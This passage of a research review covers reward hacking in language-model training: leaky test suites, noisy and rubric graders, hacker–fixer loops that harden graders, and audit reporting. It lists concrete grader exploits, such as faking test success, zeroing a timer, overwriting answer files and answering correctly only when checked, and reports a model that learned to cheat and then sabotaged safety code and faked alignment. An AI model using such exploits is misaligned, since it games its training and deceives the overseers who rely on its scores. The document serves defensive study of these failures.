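They also tried real access rules from 14 public policies. Training on these was uninformative because the task was too easy, and even the control learned nothing in 85 of 150 steps. But the model that had learned to pad still cited nearly every feature when it explained decisions under five real policies it had never seen. It had the highest average $F_1$ of the six models tested, 0.779, because citing almost everything happened to score well there, though the differences in $F_1$ were within the margin of error. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed the habit, which shows in the separate figures for recall (0.965) and precision (0.702).

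### A leaky test suite that did little damage

Arunkumar and colleagues built their faults deliberately, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied faults already present in MBPP, a set of programming problems. MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, accept some wrong programs every time. MBPP+, a related project, adds about 105 tests per problem.

Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five seeds for each reward. Zhang rewarded one group for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. Zhang preregistered the comparison, fixing the main questions and the analysis before seeing the results, and decided in advance that a loss of 1.5 percentage points on held-out problems would matter.

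The policies trained on the original tests scored 0.20 points lower on held-out problems than those trained on the extra tests, with an upper 95% confidence bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Both groups improved on the starting model. The extra tests also served as the reference, which if anything should have favoured the policies trained on them. Two other small models also stayed within the 1.5-point limit.

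This happened even though the original tests rewarded many wrong programs. Before training, Zhang had sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The ranking of problems by this share had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by false rewards during training. On problems that the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

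Some of these were false alarms from the extra tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives in the main experiment and confirmed that 47.6% were really wrong. Other causes included faulty extra tests, invalid inputs and time limits. Earlier versions of the review put the figure at 68.8% and then 59.9%. It fell as Zhang accepted more of these explanations.

The share of rewards that were false also stayed nearly flat, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. When both right and wrong programs in a group passed, they earned the same reward, so the reward didn't favour the wrong ones. In about 12% of groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, and there the reward did push the policy towards wrong programs. But the wrong programs shared no trick that the policy could learn. On the problem with the most persistent false rewards, all 55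 confirmed wrong programs were different. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, so Zhang concludes that the tests mostly selected existing errors rather than creating new ones.

The flaw still distorted the measurements. Policies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, with no matching gain on held-out problems. The study could not reliably detect a true loss between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

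### Errors that average out and errors that persist

Plesner and colleagues also trained on MBPP, but with random grading errors. In their main experiment, each time an 8-billion-parameter model attempted a problem, the grader reversed its verdicts on the whole group of responses with a fixed probability, the error rate. Without errors, the model's final score was 89.0%. With error rates of up to 20%, it stayed within 1 point of that. At 30% it was 2 points lower, and at 40% it fell substantially. These are averages over a few seeds, and at a 20% error rate the confidence interval allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

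The arithmetic explains why the model tolerated so many errors. Reversing every verdict in a group reverses every advantage. If $A$ is a response's correct advantage, its average over many encounters is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

At a 20% error rate, an advantage of +1.73 shrinks to about +1.04 but keeps the correct sign. Random errors on single responses are more disruptive because they change the ranking within a group. At a 10% error rate, they lowered the model's best score to 86.4%, compared with 89.1% for whole-group errors, although the 86.4% figure comes from only two runs.

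This averaging fails if the grader makes the same mistake every time. Plesner and colleagues say their random errors don't model persistent blind spots. They also trained a model with rewards from two language model judges, whose mistakes can depend on the content of the response. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 87.1%, compared with 90.0% for accurate tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 70.4%, then fell to 65.2% while the judge's rewards kept rising. They did one training run with each judge, so these results are suggestive at best.

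Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted persistent errors in a grader for decimal arithmetic. With an accurate grader, their two models improved from about 20% correct to 90%. What happened with a faulty one depended on what it mistakenly rewarded or rejected:

| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower learning, similar final score |
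| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Improvement stops early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Correct answers almost disappear |

The two words had different effects because models learned different behaviors along with them. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, mostly correctly, while one that learned to mention Python wrote code and made up the code's output. For $332.419 - 993.538 + 740.756$, one such response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

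To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues took the responses that contained a given phrase and averaged the advantages an accurate grader would have given them. A negative average means responses with the phrase tend to be worse than others. Rewarding such a phrase caused a collapse if it was common at the start, but a rare one usually faded before doing harm. Phrases with a positive average tended to stop improvement early, because the policy soon used them in every response and every response earned the reward. A developer can calculate this average before training by scoring a batch of outputs with the reference grader.

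False negatives did less lasting harm. One grader rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly every correct answer. One of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But a policy can't learn anything about a kind of question if the grader rejects every answer to it.

A grader with a lower overall error rate can even lead to worse training. Egashira and colleagues changed the grader that accepted answers close to the correct one so that it accepted only those above it, or only those below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but training went worse, apparently because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate. Arunkumar and colleagues propose selection error as a better predictor. For a pass-or-fail grader, however, selection error is the average of the false positive and false negative rates, so the one-sided grader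 would have scored better on it too.

### When exploitation grows

Rubrics give a policy many chances to earn undeserved credit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reference was a panel of three leading models from different companies.

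Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Before training, the weak grader had wrongly credited a criterion in only about 10% of its medical verdicts, so that figure greatly understated how unreliable its new credits would become.

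Many of the mistakes were simple, such as crediting a criterion that required two things when the response supplied only one, or treating a claim as stated when the response only implied it. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

An independent medical benchmark, HealthBench, gave similar results. Under the weak grader, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong grader it was still rising at the end of training.

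A better grader couldn't fix flaws in the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts. When the same judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, so adding material usually raised the score. A trial run that used the same rubric with a better judge would have missed this decline. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, and the reference judges are also models, so they may share some of the graders' mistakes.

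They also found a possible warning sign that needs no panel. At intervals, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected its responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak graders' rewards kept rising. This doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues, who rule out a signal guaranteed to work for any grader. The signal worked in these runs, but Mahmoud and colleagues needed the panel's scores to establish that.

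### How much do grader errors matter?

| Study | Errors | Model size (parameters) | Length of training | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Planted, mostly persistent | About 4 billion | 150 steps in most runs | From none to a score 0.23 below the control |
| Zhang | Natural and persistent | 1 to 1.5 billion | 400 steps, and 800 in a follow-up | Loss of 0.20 points in the main test |
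| Plesner and colleagues | Mostly planted and random | 4 to 9 billion | About 260 steps | Within 1 point at error rates up to 20% in the main test |
| Egashira and colleagues | Planted, mostly persistent | 1.7 and 7 billion | 500 steps | From a delay to near-total collapse |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Natural and persistent | 7 to 32 billion | Five passes through the data | Early gains, partly lost under the weak grader |

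Whether a grader's errors are persistent explains much of the disagreement, so a developer can't use the 20% in Plesner and colleagues' main test as a general tolerance for faulty graders. But persistent errors don't always cause damage, since those in Zhang's study did not.

The policy also has to be able to reach the errors and gain from them. Padding helped with almost any explanation in Arunkumar and colleagues' task, and mentioning Python worked on every sum. Zhang's policies would have needed a different wrong program for each problem, and a wrong program could at best earn the same reward as a correct one. The most plausible reading is that a grader does the most harm when one easy habit earns undeserved reward across many tasks. None of these studies tested that directly on natural errors. A direct test could keep the number of false positives fixed and vary how many of them a single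 habit can trigger.

Model size explains less than one might expect, since flawed graders stopped or reversed progress in models about as small as Zhang's. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak grader with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and exploitation grew by about 25 percentage points in both, as it had at the original size. But all of these models are small by current standards, and a more capable one might find exploits that they couldn't.

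Longer training can make things worse, as the decline after step 200 in the medical run shows. Yet Egashira and colleagues' lenient grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer after about 50 steps, while Zhang saw no growth in false rewards even after 800. Zhang's follow-up was fairly convincing for one of its two models, but for the other it would have missed a rise of four percentage points more often than not. It also reused the same short problems, so it provides little evidence about long tasks.

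Tests that take little compute are most useful for showing a developer where to look. Zhang's audit accurately predicted which problems would give false rewards, but not whether the policy would get worse. If the audit finds only scattered mistakes, a short trial run may be enough. If many of the mistakes follow one pattern, the developer should train for longer, with a model good enough at the task to exploit that pattern.

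### Effects beyond the task

A policy that learns to cheat on its training tasks may also behave differently elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model ways to cheat on coding tasks, through extra training documents or its prompt, and then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments they knew were vulnerable.

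The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned with its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A trial run that checks for side effects only in conversation could therefore miss them.

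MacDiarmid and colleagues chose vulnerable environments and made sure the model knew about the exploits, so their experiment shows that cheating can spread in this way but doesn't measure how often it does under an ordinary flawed reward. The UK AI Security Institute has replicated part of the result.

Whether the exploits counted as cheating also mattered. When the training prompt presented them as acceptable, the model still learned to use them, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A leaky test suite may differ in an important way, because a model can earn a false reward from it through a mistake rather than by cheating. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment did not resemble cheating, but did not test whether that protected the models. A small loss on held-out coding problems therefore can't rule out changes in other behaviour, and a developer who sees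 deliberate cheating in a trial run should test for such changes separately.

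## Repairing a reward and checking the repair

A developer who finds a flaw can repair the grader, drop the affected tasks, limit the optimisation, or keep the flawed reward and state why.

Repair makes most sense when the right verdict is clear or when one change protects many tasks. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, one grader checks a program that lays out web pages. Most page elements have the same correct value for one setting, so a program that always printed that value would often be right. The grader therefore credits an element only if all its layout values are correct. When a hack depends on the policy's access to something, the repair is to remove that access. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which the tests ran in a separate environment that the policy could not alter. A model then examined the passing submissions, and any it classified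 as hacks got zero reward.

Dropping a task is quicker than repairing it, but the policy then learns nothing from it. When Dan and colleagues revised SWE-bench Pro, they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. They edited faulty instructions but usually discarded a task if its tests were at fault. Of the 34 tasks whose main fault was insufficient tests, they discarded 33, including one whose tests could be passed by a cache that never stored anything. Judging the 200 tasks that their audits had flagged took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours, or about two hours per task. Some tasks have to be dropped because they can't be repaired. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, mention a task that asks an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion,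 so no grader there can check whether the agent overwrote the file first.

A developer can limit optimisation without knowing what the exploit is, for example by stopping early or penalising distance from the starting policy. But true quality may start to fall while the proxy is still rising, so *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* says a stopping rule needs protected evidence of quality. Moya and colleagues prove a related limit. Suppose a grader accepts answers of types A and B, and one type is wrong. A good correction makes the wrong type rarer without making the right type rarer. But the training record looks the same whichever type is wrong, so no correction based on that record alone can be guaranteed to work. Trusted labels for some of the accepted answers can show which type is wrong. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* adds that weaker optimisation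 doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and that a reshaped reward can still fail under excessive optimisation.

Accepting the flaw can also be reasonable. In Zhang's experiment, MBPP's leaky tests barely harmed held-out performance. A developer with a similarly small model and similarly scattered errors might decide that better tests aren't worth the effort.

If the policy is likely to learn to cheat deliberately, the developer can say in the training prompts that the exploits are acceptable, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did, to stop the cheating from spreading to other behaviour. These prompts don't change the reward function, so it still rewards the exploit. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that asking for an unwanted behaviour during training can also make a model less sycophantic and less toxic afterwards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that training a model on synthetic documents saying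 that hacking is acceptable instilled the belief but, unlike the prompts, didn't protect against misalignment.

### The hacker–fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues automate repair with three language model agents: a hacker (the attacker), a fixer, and a solver that does the task honestly.

1. The solver attempts the original task up to four times. If it never passes, the loop skips the task, since the solver couldn't later show that a repair still accepts honest work.
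2. The hacker tries to pass without doing the task. It has three attempts and sees summaries of its failures. If all three fail, the loop stops and labels the task robust.
3. The fixer studies the exploit and edits a copy of the grader to block it. It can also object that the hacker solved the task legitimately.
4. The solver attempts the task once under the edited grader. If it passes, the edit stays. Otherwise the loop discards the edit, and the fixer tries again with a record of the failure.
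5. The hacker attacks the new version, and the cycle repeats for up to ten rounds.

In the full version, the hacker can read the grader's code in most rounds, and fixers working on different tasks share general repairs. Zhong and colleagues ran it with Gemini 3 Flash on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, then tried to pass the original and repaired graders without seeing their code.

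| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Passed before repair | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a hint | 50.4% | 39.5% |
| Attacks without a hint | 39.2% | 16.7% |
| Honest attempts | 76.1% | 65.2% |

Each hint described one of eight published exploits, such as replacing the program that runs the tests with one that reports success. The repairs blocked these exploits less well than they blocked the attacks Gemini devised itself.

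The repairs also eliminated about one in seven of the honest passes. In a task that involved debugging a statistical model, a fixer added a test that compared the solution's gradients with correct ones. The test blocked programs that faked convergence, but it also rejected honest solutions that used regularisation, a standard technique. Because the solver makes only one attempt per repair, a repair that rejects some honest solutions can easily pass the check.

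The hacker's access to the code made a large difference. When the hacker couldn't read the grader, hinted attacks succeeded 56.2% of the time after repair, up from 51.6% before (pooled over several runs). That rise could be due to chance. But when a model judge excluded attackers that had solved the task honestly, the rise was larger, from 42.9% to 50.7%, and unlikely to be due to chance. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the hacker never tried attacks like the published ones, so the fixers left those routes open and added code that the attacks could use.

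KernelBench scores programs for graphics processors by their speed, so an agent can appear infinitely fast by replacing the clock with a function that always returns zero. The loop cut the success rate of published exploits from 62% to 0%. However, to save effort, Zhong and colleagues had tested each repair only on the reference solution, not on new solutions written by a solver. One repair blocked the standard method for loading custom code, and the test missed this because the reference solution never used that method. As a result, the final grader also rejected every honest attempt by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers then showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed, and it loosened two checks. After that, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's passed, while the exploits still failed.

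### Hardening against a stronger attacker

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked whether a weaker model can protect a grader from a stronger one. They first moved the grader into its own environment, which receives only a specified list of files from the agent. GPT-5.6 Luna then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair, and each repair had to pass three checks:

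- A reviewing model looked for repairs that weakened a requirement or changed the task.
- The new grader had to accept every honest solution in a stored collection.
- A fresh solver, with no access to the grader or the reference solution, had to complete the task.

The table shows how often Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, passed 102 Terminal-Bench tasks at each stage.

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Original grader | After separation | After the loop |
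|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the grader's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation alone accounted for more than two thirds of the fall from 69.9% to 12.1%, so a developer should probably start there. The loop accounted for most of the improvement against an attacker that could read the code, but that attacker still succeeded at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of tasks. A policy in training usually can't read the grader, but it may learn a good deal about it from thousands of scored attempts, so neither 12.1% nor 63.1% is a direct estimate of its chance of success.

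One KernelBench task shows why the loop has to attack again after each repair. The agent must write a fast program that averages the values in a large array. The hacker found five exploits in turn, each of which worked on the grader as it stood after the previous repair:

| Exploit | Repair |
|---|---|
| Overwrite the saved correct answers with zeros, then return zeros | Accept only the solution file from the agent |
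| Read the saved correct answers | Run the solution before those answers exist |
| Alter the reference program | Remove the solution's permission to change it |
| Return correct results when checked and zeros when timed | Check the output of every timed run |
| Compute the answer once and reuse it | Use a new input for every run |

The next three attacks failed and the loop stopped.

For comparison, Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated grader and then repaired it once, with the same kinds of checks. When Opus 5 could see the code, it succeeded in 83.3% of attacks on these graders, compared with 63.1% on graders repaired through the full loop. The loop cost about six times as much, but its recorded cost was only about $1.45 per task.

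Without the three checks on repairs, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed at the end. In one task, where the agent writes an image classifier, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair. A fresh solver then wrote a program that needed a file the repair no longer copied to the grader. The loop rejected the repair, and the fixer put the file back on the list of files to copy.

### Repairs need tests of their own

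Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block known exploits on SWE-bench Verified, then ran them on the reference fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. One test would pass only if a function that encodes special characters decoded them instead. If a developer added such a test to the reward, it would penalize correct solutions.

Asking a model whether the repairs worked was not a reliable substitute for running them. In a version of the procedure without the check on the reference fix, a model judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired. Running the tests confirmed only 1. Across four versions of the procedure, the judge endorsed 92 tests, of which 61 gave a clear answer when Rajan ran them:

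| Result on the reference fix | Result on the exploit | What the test does | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Blocks the exploit | 31 |
| Passes | Passes | Blocks nothing | 16 |
| Fails | Either | Rejects correct work | 14 |

A repair must therefore accept the reference and reject the exploit.

The developer should also confirm that the exploit still passes the *old* grader, because an exploit that fails only because part of it is missing can make a useless repair look successful. Rajan found that a later run had overwritten a results file, so 19 of the 20 exploits targeted in one repair run were not the verified ones. In addition, a script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither problem produced an error message.

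Rajan later applied both conditions of the rule to 324 wrong fixes in a training set, and the model wrote a working test for 290 of them. For the other 34, none of the model's tests met both conditions. A developer could drop those examples.

The developer should test a repaired grader on at least one reference solution and one exploit. The KernelBench repairs showed that a grader can accept the reference and reject every other correct solution, so the developer should also try correct solutions written in different ways. If the repair changes the task statement, someone has to test the new wording too. Dan and colleagues gave each edited statement to a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the edit only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

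### Repairing a hand-written reward

A hand-written reward for driving or medical treatment often has no test suite to extend. The designer usually trains an agent, watches what it does, and edits the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automate this with preference-based reward repair (PBRR). They keep the original reward and learn a correction $g$ to add to it:

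$$r_{\text{repaired}} = r_{\text{proxy}} + g.$$

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. Someone says which of two courses of action is better, and the method fits $g$ to all the answers so far, which gives the reward for the next round.

Suppose the reward gives a boat 100 points for circling in a lagoon and 60 for finishing the race, and a person prefers the boat that finishes. The correction could add more than 40 points for finishing or subtract more than 40 for circling. PBRR favours subtraction, because it assumes that a flawed reward usually errs by being too generous. It does so by minimising

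$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\underset{\text{agree}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\underset{\text{disagree}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a course of action and $g(\tau)$ is its total correction. The first term makes the repaired reward fit the preferences. The second keeps corrections small where the original reward agreed with the person. Where the two disagreed, the third keeps the correction small for the better option, so most of the change falls on the worse one. Without the last two terms, the repaired reward gave too much credit to poor actions by the reference policy just because that policy had won the comparison.

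The assumption helps, but the method doesn't depend on it, because the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink over time and the preferences can eventually outweigh it. In a simulator of insulin treatment, PBRR outperformed the other methods even though the original reward was too harsh on good care, penalising it for being expensive. Across four simulated environments, PBRR matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, within the number of comparisons allowed.

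These experiments used preferences simulated from the true reward, so they don't show how well PBRR would work with people's judgements. In the insulin simulator, training on the repaired reward for longer than in the repair rounds eventually made the policy worse. Developers should therefore test a repaired reward by training on it for as long as they plan to in actual use.

### Fitting the grader to known attacks

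Repeated repair can produce a grader that blocks the attacks used in the loop but few others. In one of Zhong and colleagues' comparisons on KernelBench, the hacker couldn't read the grader and the fixers didn't share repairs. The loop classified the grader as robust after two rounds. The success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints fell from 76% to 20%, but Claude Opus 4.7's success rate stayed at 61%. The loop had used another Gemini model as its hacker, so a developer who tested the repaired grader only with Gemini would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

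Some attackers and test cases should be kept out of the repair loop. The final attacker should preferably come from a different developer, should not see the history of earlier attacks, and should be free to run its own search. After Zeng and colleagues had separated the graders, Opus 5 did worse with a list of published exploits than with no hints, probably because the list described routes that no longer worked. Replaying old exploits checks that they stay blocked, but it can't replace a new search.

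The developer should reserve some honest solutions as well, and rerun both sets after any change, including one that only loosens the grader. When Zhong and colleagues loosened the final KernelBench grader to accept honest work, attacks still failed. Making the same change to the round-five grader raised Gemini's success without hints from 0% to 61%.

A reserved case can provide only one unbiased test. Once the fixer has seen an exploit and repaired the grader in response, that exploit is a known attack, and the developer needs unseen exploits to test the next repair. Even a long repair effort can leave many exploits undiscovered, as Rajan's attack on the repaired SWE-bench Pro showed.

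## What an audit record should contain

An audit record should state what the testers tried, who they were, how hard they searched and what they would have counted as a failure. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether "we validated the reward" describes a test that catches 20% of flawed rewards or one that catches 90%, and passing the second is much stronger evidence that the reward is sound.

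A vague record can also mislead the people who wrote it. The first version of Rajan's audit reported repairs on 9 of 11 tasks, a count based on verdicts from the unreliable model judge described earlier. The current version includes the old figures and the reason they changed.

### The fields

| Field | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Intended objective | Whether a surprising high score is a flaw or what the developer wanted |
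| Grader version and settings | Whether the results apply to the grader now in use |
| Claims and limits, with a date | Whether the testers chose a limit after seeing the result |
| Reference and its known errors | Whether a disagreement counts against the grader |
| Attacker, access and budget | Whether the attack would probably have succeeded against a flawed grader |
| All results, including failed attacks | How many attempts lie behind each reported result |
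| Dismissed flags, with reasons | Whether the testers explained away a real flaw |
| Repairs | Which exploits no longer work, and whether correct answers still pass |
| Events that void the record | When to stop relying on it |

A grader's version is easy to record incorrectly. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026), a study of a score for an AI agent's explanations, reports that the settings file saved with one dataset's results gives a scaling factor of 1.0, but the code that ran used 0.88. It is safer to record a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. In two of its studies, *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which tests models of fluid flow, committed a hash of every scored model before opening the test data. For a grader, the hashes should cover the main program, the answer key, the code that extracts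 answers and any judge's prompt.

An audit record should separate exploits that the grader blocked from attacks that failed because the budget ran out, as Zeng and colleagues do. A blocked exploit is some evidence in the grader's favour, but an attacker that ran out of budget may have been close to succeeding. The record should also keep a separate count of attempts that return no result. In Rajan's attacks on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark's software returned no result for between 7 and 21 patches per run.

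An audit record should include the text of each dismissed flag and the reason for dismissing it, because a reader can't reopen the flag without them. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) re-examined 150 programs that had passed their hidden tests, and an automated reviewer flagged 20 of them. An earlier study had discarded the text of such flags, so the researchers had to run the reviewer again to find out what problems it had flagged. They then ran each flagged program and the reference solution on the inputs named in the flags. Two programs gave a different result from the reference on an input that the hidden tests didn't cover, nine gave the same result, and nine flags contained no valid input. The two differences don't prove that those programs were wrong, because the task may allow both results.

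### Reporting that an attack found nothing

"No exploits found" should come with a number. If each trial has probability $p$ of finding an exploit, $n$ independent trials all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Rajan's attacker failed on all 61 scientific tasks it finished, so the upper bound is 3/61, or 4.9%.

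The attacker made one attempt on each of 61 graders, so the record should describe the 4.9% as an upper bound on the share of similar graders that this attacker would exploit in one attempt. The share with flaws could be higher, since Rajan's corrupted outputs exposed flaws that the attacker had missed.

In other audits, reviewers have to recognise each exploit among high-scoring outputs. If they recognise only a fraction $c$ of the exploits, the bound rises to about $3/(cn)$. With 61 trials and reviewers who catch 80%, it would be 6.1%.

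Repeating the attack on the same graders tightens the bound less than the formula implies. Ten attempts on each of the 61 graders would make 610 trials, for an apparent bound of 0.5%, but attempts on the same grader tend to end the same way. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5's three runs on SWE-bench Verified exploited 35 different tasks in total, while independent runs with the same success rate would have exploited about 45. If every attempt on a given grader ended the same way, 610 attempts would give no tighter a bound than 61.

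A training run breaks the independence assumption more seriously, because each reward changes the policy and therefore the probability that the next sample is an exploit. Suppose reviewers find no exploits in 3,000 answers from the starting policy, which gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the exploit rate. At that rate, a run that samples 100,000 answers could still contain 100 exploits, even if the policy learned nothing. If one of them is the only accepted answer in a GRPO group of eight, its advantage is +2.65, and the update makes similar answers more likely.

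The bound applies only to the policy the testers sampled, and it can go out of date quickly. In Arunkumar and colleagues' original experiment, policies trained on the sufficiency grader were citing unusually many features within the first third of training. Testers can draw new samples from copies of the policy saved during training and report a separate bound for each copy.

### Did the test apply any pressure?

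A test that finds no exploitation also means little if the system had no incentive to exploit the score. Lee and colleagues studied an AI agent that designs machine-learning models for six prediction tasks and explains its choices. Their Rationale Consistency Score (RCS) checks the explanations by removing each feature the agent claims is important, retraining the model and measuring how much accuracy falls. The score is roughly the average fall across all claims, so the agent could raise it by making one safe claim instead of eight.

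The agent's search maximised accuracy plus RCS times a weight $\lambda$. To measure how much RCS influenced the search, Lee and colleagues define a pressure ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{average of } \lambda_t \times \mathrm{RCS}_t}{\text{standard deviation of accuracy}}.$$

Here $t$ indexes the designs the agent tried. If the weighted score averages 0.002 and accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.04, then $\rho = 0.05$, and RCS will rarely change which design looks best. In Lee and colleagues' earlier setup, $\rho$ was between 0.007 and 0.089. They chose a weight of 0.1, but their code adjusted it based on the dataset and the accuracy, so the average weight applied on one dataset was 0.03. The agent didn't game RCS in this setup, but it had almost nothing to gain by doing so.

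They then raised the weight until the ratio reached about 42 on one dataset and 64 on another, and the agent still didn't make fewer claims. In a capability control, Lee and colleagues explained the scoring rule to the agent and told it to make fewer claims. It made 18% to 35% fewer on four of the six datasets. The agent was therefore able to shorten its explanations, but nothing in the search had revealed that doing so could improve the score. The search's feedback never included the number of claims, and no run tried more than 38 designs. For these reasons, Lee and colleagues call the null result "largely structural" and don't treat it as evidence that RCS resists this kind of gaming.

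The agent showed signs of gaming when it could test the effect of removing a feature before submitting its explanation. On four datasets it made fewer claims and a larger share passed, although most of these changes were small enough to be noise. On one of the four, its RCS on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016, though a special scoring rule for small models may account for part of the fall. An auditor who recorded only the pass rate would have missed this fall and reported an improvement.

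Lee and colleagues propose a reporting standard with four parts:

- Report the pressure ratio.
- Count claims separately from their scores.
- Back up any statement that the agent didn't shorten its explanations with a capability control.
- Measure the quality of explanations on data that the verifier hasn't seen.

The last three are easy to apply to other graders. For example, an auditor who reports that a policy didn't pad its answers should record the answers' length and check that the policy can pad when told to.

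The pressure ratio is less general because it compares one part of a reward with another, so it has little use when a single grader supplies the whole reward. It can also be high when the score has no influence, since adding the same bonus to every design would raise the average without changing which design is selected. Lee and colleagues therefore also report how often including RCS changed the selected design, which was in 33% of runs at the lowest nonzero weight they tested and 72% at the highest. A developer who combines several scores should record both measures.

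These results all come from one verifier, one language model and three random seeds. The number of claims differed by up to 11.4% between two runs of the same configuration.

### Preregistration and labels

Fixing a limit before testing is a simple form of preregistration, which means committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes why psychologists adopted it. In a large replication project published in 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

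Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because a researcher can keep changing the setup until it gives the desired result. Some researchers think preregistration is pointless in such cases, but Vaccaro showed the danger by testing whether language models are biased towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from a strong bias towards the number to a strong bias away from it.

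Someone auditing a grader has similar freedom and could change the judge's prompt, the set of rewrites or the treatment of crashes until the grader passes. In Vaccaro's template for behavioural experiments with AI agents, researchers list exact model versions and access dates, full prompts, rules for excluding responses, and a history of pilot tests. The history matters because a researcher could try fifteen prompts and then preregister the one that worked. A dishonest researcher could still leave the other fourteen out of the history, though Vaccaro argues that a public record makes this riskier.

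A conclusion that the grader passed needs a preregistered test, as do any reported error rates. The developer can't list in advance what an attacker will discover, but can fix the attacker's budget and stopping rule. An exploit doesn't need preregistration, because if a contradictory answer reliably earns the reward, the claim that such answers score 0 is false, however many attempts it took to find out.

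An audit record should label each result as confirmatory if it comes from a test that the researcher specified in advance, or exploratory if it comes from looking through the data. Zhang labels every claim in the study of leaky tests as confirmatory, exploratory or a check on the measuring method. The share of false positives that were really wrong, which Zhang revised twice, is exploratory. The 43.8-point difference in false-positive rates between flagged problems and the rest is confirmatory, and the revisions did not change it.

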